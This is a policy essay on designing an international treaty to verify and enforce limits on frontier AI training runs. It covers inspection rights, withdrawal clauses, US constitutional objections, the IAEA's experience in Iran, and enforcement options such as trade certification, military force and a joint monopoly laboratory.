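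*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* tries to avoid this delay. It is an illustrative text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superintelligence. An amendment to the main text would fail if any member voted against it. But a majority of a 15-member executive council could change definitions and methods, and decide whether to keep an emergency change to the compute limits. Ten members would have to be present, so six votes could be enough. The United States would have a permanent seat on the council but no veto there. A veto over amendments therefore protects a government only if the limits it cares about can be changed only by amendment.

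### Inspectors, sites and records

After the spying in Iraq, any government would want a say in who inspects it. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the IAEA needs a country's consent before assigning an inspector there. But a country can use this right to get rid of the best inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several, and the IAEA's director-general said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced team there. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would require both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspection team. The agency and its members would keep lists of approved inspectors, which would at least prevent an argument about names from delaying an urgent visit.

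A host may also want to close a site temporarily. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, either side could suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Baker quotes analysts who say that the parties refused to limit how often or how long they could do this, although they expected such suspensions to be rare.

A similar clause for AI would need a time limit. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s, so 32,000 of them could finish it unseen during a three-month suspension. Finishing it in two weeks would take about 207,000 chips, which only the largest data centres have. A short suspension would therefore protect a country under attack without giving most developers enough time to cheat.

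Limits on data protect a host after inspectors leave. Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets. Hosts examine the inspectors' equipment when it arrives and escort the inspectors during visits. An AI treaty could go further and require the inspectorate to delete its raw records after a month, so that nobody could steal them later.

Deleting records early would make slow violations harder to find. If three data centres secretly shared a 100-day run, a month's records would show less than a third of it, and inspectors could not go back to add up the rest. They could reduce the problem by keeping a total of unexplained chip time for each site and deleting everything else.

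Restrictions on sharing data have a different drawback. The test-ban network shares its raw data with all members, but few governments would let a rival see detailed records from their AI laboratories. If only the secretariat sees the records, the other governments have to trust its conclusions. Its officials then gain some of the authority that states were supposed to keep by denying the body a power of judgement.

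### Money and judges

Member states usually approve an international body's budget, and a large contributor can also stop paying. In 2011 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, admitted Palestine. American law then required the US government to stop its contributions, which were about 22% of the budget. UNESCO cut programmes but kept Palestine as a member. So a contributor can punish a decision without being able to reverse it, and the cuts may fall on work that it values. If a funding cut reduced an inspectorate's visits from ten a year to eight, across forty data centres, each site's yearly chance of inspection would fall from 25% to 20%.

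Court review seems to protect states more strongly, though they can still lose. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation lets states appeal to the International Court of Justice against the aviation organisation's council's decisions in disputes. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates appealed in 2018, after closing their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and lost in 2020.

The WHO waited almost three years for the International Court of Justice to rule on its request for an opinion on nuclear weapons. Over three years, the compute needed for a given AI result would fall almost twentyfold if it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. If a disputed rule stays in force during a case, a company may lose years of work to an unlawful order, but if the court suspends the rule, a state can weaken the treaty just by suing.

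Access to the court is limited too. A state cannot request an advisory opinion, and WHO's case reached the judges only because WHO itself had asked. The court is also an outside authority, so a government that dislikes foreign inspectors may dislike foreign judges as well. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it.

Member states can review a decision much faster. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the executive council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. But states vote according to their interests, and the majority that approved an expansion of the mandate is unlikely to find it unlawful.

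### Objections from the US Constitution

American critics can also object that the Constitution forbids some of what an AI body would do. Congress has already had to deal with foreign inspectors in private plants, in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

**Delegation to foreign officials.** The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws and prescribes who may appoint officials with significant authority. If a council abroad lowered the training ceiling and the new number automatically became American law, a company could face punishment under a rule that no American official had adopted. A federal appeals court considered a similar problem in 2006, when an environmental group tried to enforce decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States joined. The court treated the decisions as political commitments, partly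 because enforcing them as law would have raised serious constitutional questions.

An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting Congress or an American agency adopt each new ceiling. The United States might then act late or refuse, and other members would have to decide whether to wait for it. The objection applies much less to inspectors who only count chips and report the number, because they make no law.

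**Searches of private firms.** The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. Under the 1998 law, if a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government has to ask a judge for a warrant. It must tell the judge what it has been told about why the OPCW chose that plant, according to the law's text on GovInfo. The judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the government's sworn statement meets the law's conditions. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

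This could work for AI data centres. A judge can easily confirm that inspectors chose a site by lottery. A tip from a foreign intelligence service is harder to use, since the service may not want an American court to know how it got the information. The strictest test would therefore apply to the inspections most likely to find a hidden training run.

The 1998 law adds two protections for companies. The government may not require anyone to give up a constitutional right in return for a federal contract or benefit. If an AI law had the same rule, officials could not require a company to consent to searches in advance in order to sell models to the army. A company can also sue the US government if an inspector takes or reveals the company's secrets. It must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress by diplomatic and other means. Once the company presents enough initial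 evidence, the government must disprove the claim.

If the government loses, the U.S. Congress requires it to impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years. That might discourage leaks, but it could also discourage good experts from becoming inspectors. With AI, taxpayers could owe billions of dollars for a single leaked training method.

The law also goes beyond what the Constitution requires. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, according to the text on GovInfo. He can also reject an individual inspector as a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and no court can review his decision, according to the text on Justia, a legal publisher's site. Domestically, these powers answer the sovereignty objection almost completely. But the chemical treaty does not let an accused state refuse a challenge inspection, so a president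 who refused one would break the treaty.

The exception would do far more damage in an AI treaty. Few chemical plants are important to national security, but a president could plausibly say that every leading AI laboratory is. China could pass the same law. Each government would then keep control over its own sites, and neither could rely on inspections of the other's.

**Federal power over the states.** Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb slightly and treated it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law, which makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon. Bond argued that the Constitution leaves such crimes to the states, and that a treaty could not give Congress a power it otherwise lacked.

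In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn Bond's conviction, but most avoided the constitutional question. The majority held that a law putting a treaty into effect does not reach purely local crimes unless Congress clearly says so. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, only three justices would have recognised limits on the treaty power that courts could enforce. One of them, Antonin Scalia, thought that the law did cover Bond and was unconstitutional for that reason, a view Meyer disputes in *Trick or Treaty Power*.

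The Bond case is a weak precedent against inspections of large data centres. Congress could satisfy the majority's test by naming data centres in the law. It can also regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty, and a company that sells AI services across the country is plainly engaged in interstate commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* notes that the justices did not have to decide whether this power could have supported Bond's conviction. The objection would be more serious if a treaty reached a hobbyist with a few chips or a student's unpublished research.

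### Expiry and withdrawal

A government can accept a risky agreement more easily if it knows how to leave. But under international law, a state generally cannot leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

The simplest way for a state to leave a treaty is to let it expire. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties used the extension, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement to limit frontier AI. If members cannot agree by then on the conditions for relaxing the limit, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

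Any important member that wants the limit to end can refuse to extend it, which gives that member considerable power. And if the treaty restricts training but not construction, a company that needs a year to build a data centre can start building at the end of the fourth year and begin a huge training run on the day the five-year limit lapses. Inspectors might watch the whole project without finding a violation.

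A right to withdraw lets a state leave early. Finke argues that a state with too little freedom inside an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. An open departure is better for the other members than secret cheating because it at least warns them. He recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the period in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites.

Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the limit when the outsider's data centre was ready. If there were no such outsider, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

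But a member can use the same short notice to leave with a head start. Suppose it prepares its data centre, training data and code before announcing its departure. Its rivals give notice the same day but need 12 months to build what they lack, the fastest schedule Finke cites for a planned gigawatt data centre. The table compares that member's head start with how long loyal members would have to wait after an outsider finished building in four months.

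| Notice period | Example | Head start for a member that breaks away | Wait for members after the outsider is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Chemical Weapons Convention (90 days) | 9 months | None |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 8 months | None |
| 6 months | START I | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | Outer Space Treaty | None | 8 months |

On these assumptions, no notice period solves both problems. The draft on If Anyone Builds It deals with the first by strongly discouraging withdrawal. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them. After it left, other members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The right to withdraw would therefore be of little use to a government that joined mainly because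 it could leave.

States could instead keep inspectors in place during the notice period and forbid the departing member to install more chips. That would not stop a country that already had enough chips for a training run above 10^26 FLOP. But the United States and China both have enough, so either could begin training soon after its own notice ended, and the head start would be much shorter than in the table. A four-month notice period seems reasonable for a treaty that limits only training runs. If the treaty also limited how many chips each country could own, rivals would have to build new data centres before responding, so they would need a notice period closer to a year.

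## Who acts when a body that only verifies finds a violation

A government that wants to exceed an AI limit does not have to withdraw from the treaty. It can stay in and cheat. If inspectors catch it, a verification-limited body sends the other members a report, and a critic can fairly ask what the report achieves:

1. After the report, either somebody makes the violator stop or pay, or nobody does.
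2. If nobody does, the violator carries on and the body has not reduced the risk.
3. If somebody does, that party is exercising authority over the violator, which is governing.
4. So the body is either useless or part of a system of government.

This dilemma is less serious when the violator is a company. If an American company hides a training run from its own government, that government will want to know, and American courts can deal with the company, so enforcement stays with the government Americans elected. But if the government is itself the violator, or protects the company, nobody inside the country will act on the report, and outsiders have to decide whether they will. The IAEA, which can report a breach of nuclear safeguards but cannot punish one, is in this position in Iran.

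### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June.

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, describes what followed. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency's director-general,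 Rafael Grossi, did say that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but he insisted that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared that agreement dead in November.

A second war began in February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites. Iran has let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but none of the bombed ones.

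On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The agency's Statute says the board "shall report" non-compliance, but the board had put off doing so three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. The Council can impose sanctions only with nine votes and no veto, and two of the members that hold a veto, Russia and China, had opposed the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

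In its November report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It cannot tell whether Iran has diverted any, because it has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected.

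### What Iran suggests about AI

The agency could not compel anyone in 2006 either, but its report that year led the Security Council to order Iran to halt some nuclear activities and later to impose sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The main difference twenty years later is that the great powers no longer agree. An AI body would face this problem from the start, since the United States and China have most of the computing power and each could veto sanctions against itself.

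Iran, Russia and China also complained that the 2026 referral risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". A state under suspicion can therefore cite a narrow mandate to resist any response to what inspectors find.

Israel and the United States used force where the agency could not. They destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair its damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The attacks also left inspectors, who had worked in Iran almost every day before June 2025, unable to account for the uranium. The trade-off could be worse with AI. Even a model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive, so an attacker might destroy the data centre and miss the model.

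Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The timing does not show that the findings caused the attacks, and Israel can hardly have planned its campaign in the single day after the board's vote. But an attacker can use a finding as justification, and a government deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centres will consider that. No wording in the inspectors' mandate can control how other states use their reports.

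In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, Brundage argues that the IAEA had good access and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but neither prevented a war. He still wants a similar body for AI because almost every government wants to avoid some of the same things, such as AI systems that escape control. But he doubts that it could settle what to do about a state that rejects the rules.

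### Three ways to make a report matter

The second premise of the dilemma is true only if nobody ever responds. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *d* the chance that inspectors detect it, *q* the chance that other states respond, and *C* what the response costs the cheat. Cheating is a bad bet when

*d* × *q* × *C* > *G*

Suppose that *G* is 10 and *C* is 50, and that inspectors raise *d* from 20% to 90%. If other states respond half the time, the expected loss from cheating rises from 5 to 22.5. That is more than the gain of 10, so inspectors can make cheating unprofitable without any power to punish. If other states respond only one time in ten, the expected loss is 4.5 even with inspectors, which is less than the gain. Inspectors raise *d*, and a report that everybody trusts may also raise *q* a little. The designs below are meant to raise *q* or *C*, or to make detection easier.

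**Trade restrictions.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries respond with routine trade restrictions. An International AI Organization would develop minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would need to adopt the standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Shipping already works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits states but has no enforcement power, and ports can detain or turn away the ships of a country that falls short.

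The organisation would decide who gets a certificate, and each member would apply the trade ban through its own laws. A country outside the system would have no legal duty to follow the standards but would lose sales if it didn't. Trager and colleagues think this leaves national governments room to choose how they regulate. The organisation would normally monitor a company directly only if the company's own government asked it to. This arrangement protects secrets well, but the organisation would depend on the American and Chinese governments for most of what it knew about American and Chinese companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspections to regular lift inspections, which people trust more when somebody other than the building's owner does them.

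After a violation, each state usually hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing it. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version of their scheme, in which a country must write the trade bans into its law to get its own certificate. Punishment then becomes the default, and a member that wants to spare an ally has to persuade the others to change the rules.

That would raise *q* a great deal, but it would also give the organisation more authority. Suppose it withdraws India's certificate. Customs officers in Brazil would then have to turn away some Indian goods, and Brazil's congress could not make an exception without risking Brazil's own certificate. In the weaker version, where each legislature decides whether to impose a ban, Brazil would keep the choice and India would have less to fear.

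Neither version would work well against the United States. If it failed certification, members would have to give up a very large range of American products, and many would probably leave the system instead. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version could fall apart if a few key markets left. Their proposal also leaves out military AI.

Withholding chips may not remain much of a threat either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because a few suppliers can withhold uranium and plutonium, and that AI has no equivalent. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up. Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear materials because so few companies can make the best ones. Both could be right, since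 inspectors might track chips well for some years even as the threat of withholding them steadily weakens.

**Force.** The draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published on the If Anyone Builds It website makes *C* as large as possible. If the treaty's executive council finds a violation, the council can require a member to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes on data centres.

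If a member has "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, it may use necessary and proportionate force as a last resort, without waiting for the council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

The attacking state is therefore the first judge of the evidence. It would not have to prove the other side's intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. An estimate that puts compute slightly above the ceiling could become grounds for an air strike, even though such estimates depend on assumptions about how fast the chips ran.

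Non-members could be attacked under rules they never accepted. The draft invokes the right of self-defence, but most international lawyers limit that right to cases where an armed attack has happened or is about to happen, and a training run is hard to describe as either. This objection looks minor if superintelligence would kill everyone, as the drafters believe, but if they are wrong, the treaty would excuse wars over computing records.

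The drafters reply that states can already attack a programme they fear, so it is better to have written rules against abuse. This argument has some merit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the same institute, examines a world in which states restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and how to make that world more stable.

The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) argues that the precedent is dangerous because the strikes damage the IAEA's credibility and encourage other states to attack first. Later events partly support that worry. Under the draft, an attack must end once the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, but a country under attack may refuse to let the agency in, as Iran has done with the IAEA. The attacker could also decide for itself that the threat had passed and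 end the operation, which would leave it in control throughout.

The treaty would also need both leading AI powers as members, because few countries would bomb data centres in the United States or China. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose depends on a coalition led by those two countries, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The international monopoly on advanced AI that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss would mainly raise *d*, because any large training run outside the joint project would be illegal. Wasil describes one version, the "Island model" proposed by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. A joint laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility, and everyone else would have to stay out of the field.

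Whoever controlled the laboratory would decide what to build, when it was safe and who could use it. Those decisions matter much more than a training ceiling, and a country with a minority of the votes would have to accept them. Somebody would still have to shut down an illegal project, and a laboratory with the world's most capable AI systems might be able to do that itself.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This weakens the case for a monopoly, but also for a strict ceiling backed only by verification. They see a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, a non-proliferation regime with rules on use, like the one for nuclear weapons. They think it is too early to say which approach is most feasible for AI.

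| | Certification | Draft treaty | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a violation | The international organisation | The executive council, or any member that decides to act first | The project's inspectors or its members |
| Who responds | Members, through their trade laws | The council, or any member, by force if necessary | Members, or possibly the project itself |
| Effect on states that never joined | They lose trade | They risk attack | They come under pressure to give up advanced AI |
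| What a member gives up | Some control over trade policy, more in the stronger version | Control over its AI hardware, and the right to retaliate if attacked | Its own development of advanced AI |

Only the weaker form of certification is compatible with a narrow mandate, and even there the organisation sets standards as well as checking them.

### What a report can do without a penalty

Some states would rather hold back than race, provided that their rivals hold back too. Suppose a government values the outcomes as follows: 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival is holding back, it does better to hold back when

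4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. A trusted report that raises *p* from 50% to 80% would then stop this government from racing, although nobody has punished or threatened anyone. Here the second premise of the dilemma is simply false.

If the same government values racing alone at 5, it does better to race whatever it believes about its rival. Trump's remarks about winning suggest that his government values racing alone at something closer to 5. In that case, reassurance alone won't keep it from racing, and cheating has to have consequences.

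The rival could respond by resuming its own training. International law generally lets a state suspend a treaty towards a party that has seriously broken it. Resuming training answers the third premise well, because a government that takes back its own freedom of action is not governing anybody else. It also requires no council, certificate or air force. But it restarts the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, and it deters only if the injured state is able to race, so China could threaten the United States in this way but Kenya could not.

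A report is useful as an early warning only if it arrives while there is still time to act. Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to give diplomats time to respond. He thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or less. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take longer, about 100 days on 29,000 H100 chips or ten days on 290,000.

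The IAEA's board took 454 days to go from its finding against Iran to the referral. In that time the smaller cluster could have completed four and a half such runs. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to send its data to governments within days, without waiting for a council to agree on a verdict. The process in the If Anyone Builds It draft is much faster than the IAEA's, at least on paper. It gives an accused state five days to explain itself and requires states to open suspected sites within 24 hours of the agency calling a challenge inspection.

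National regulators could gain from the reports even if foreign governments ignored them. Few countries have enough specialists to check a frontier developer's claims, and Trager and colleagues would let governments borrow the international organisation's staff. Borrowed staff would strengthen a small country's control over companies on its territory, and the home government would still impose any fine. They would help less where the law gives regulators little to enforce, as US federal law does on safety incidents.

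Wasil also thinks inspections are worth having even without guaranteed enforcement. He expects compliance with any AI agreement to vary with politics, so the aim should be to gain time for safety research, not to hold back advanced AI forever. He suggests Hogarth's laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years. The Iran nuclear deal is a discouraging precedent for such long periods. It took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018, while inspectors could still see what Iran was doing.

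States often settle for much less than inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that the lack of formal verification in the Biological Weapons Convention allowed some members to break it. An AI body that could only report would at least make secret violations harder.

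A body that only verifies could also do harm if governments relied on it too much. A legislature might put off its own AI law because international inspectors were already watching, then find that nobody acted on what they saw. The IAEA has avoided giving false comfort about Iran by saying openly what it cannot verify. An AI inspectorate would need the same freedom to say publicly that it had lost access to a data centre, even if the government concerned objected.
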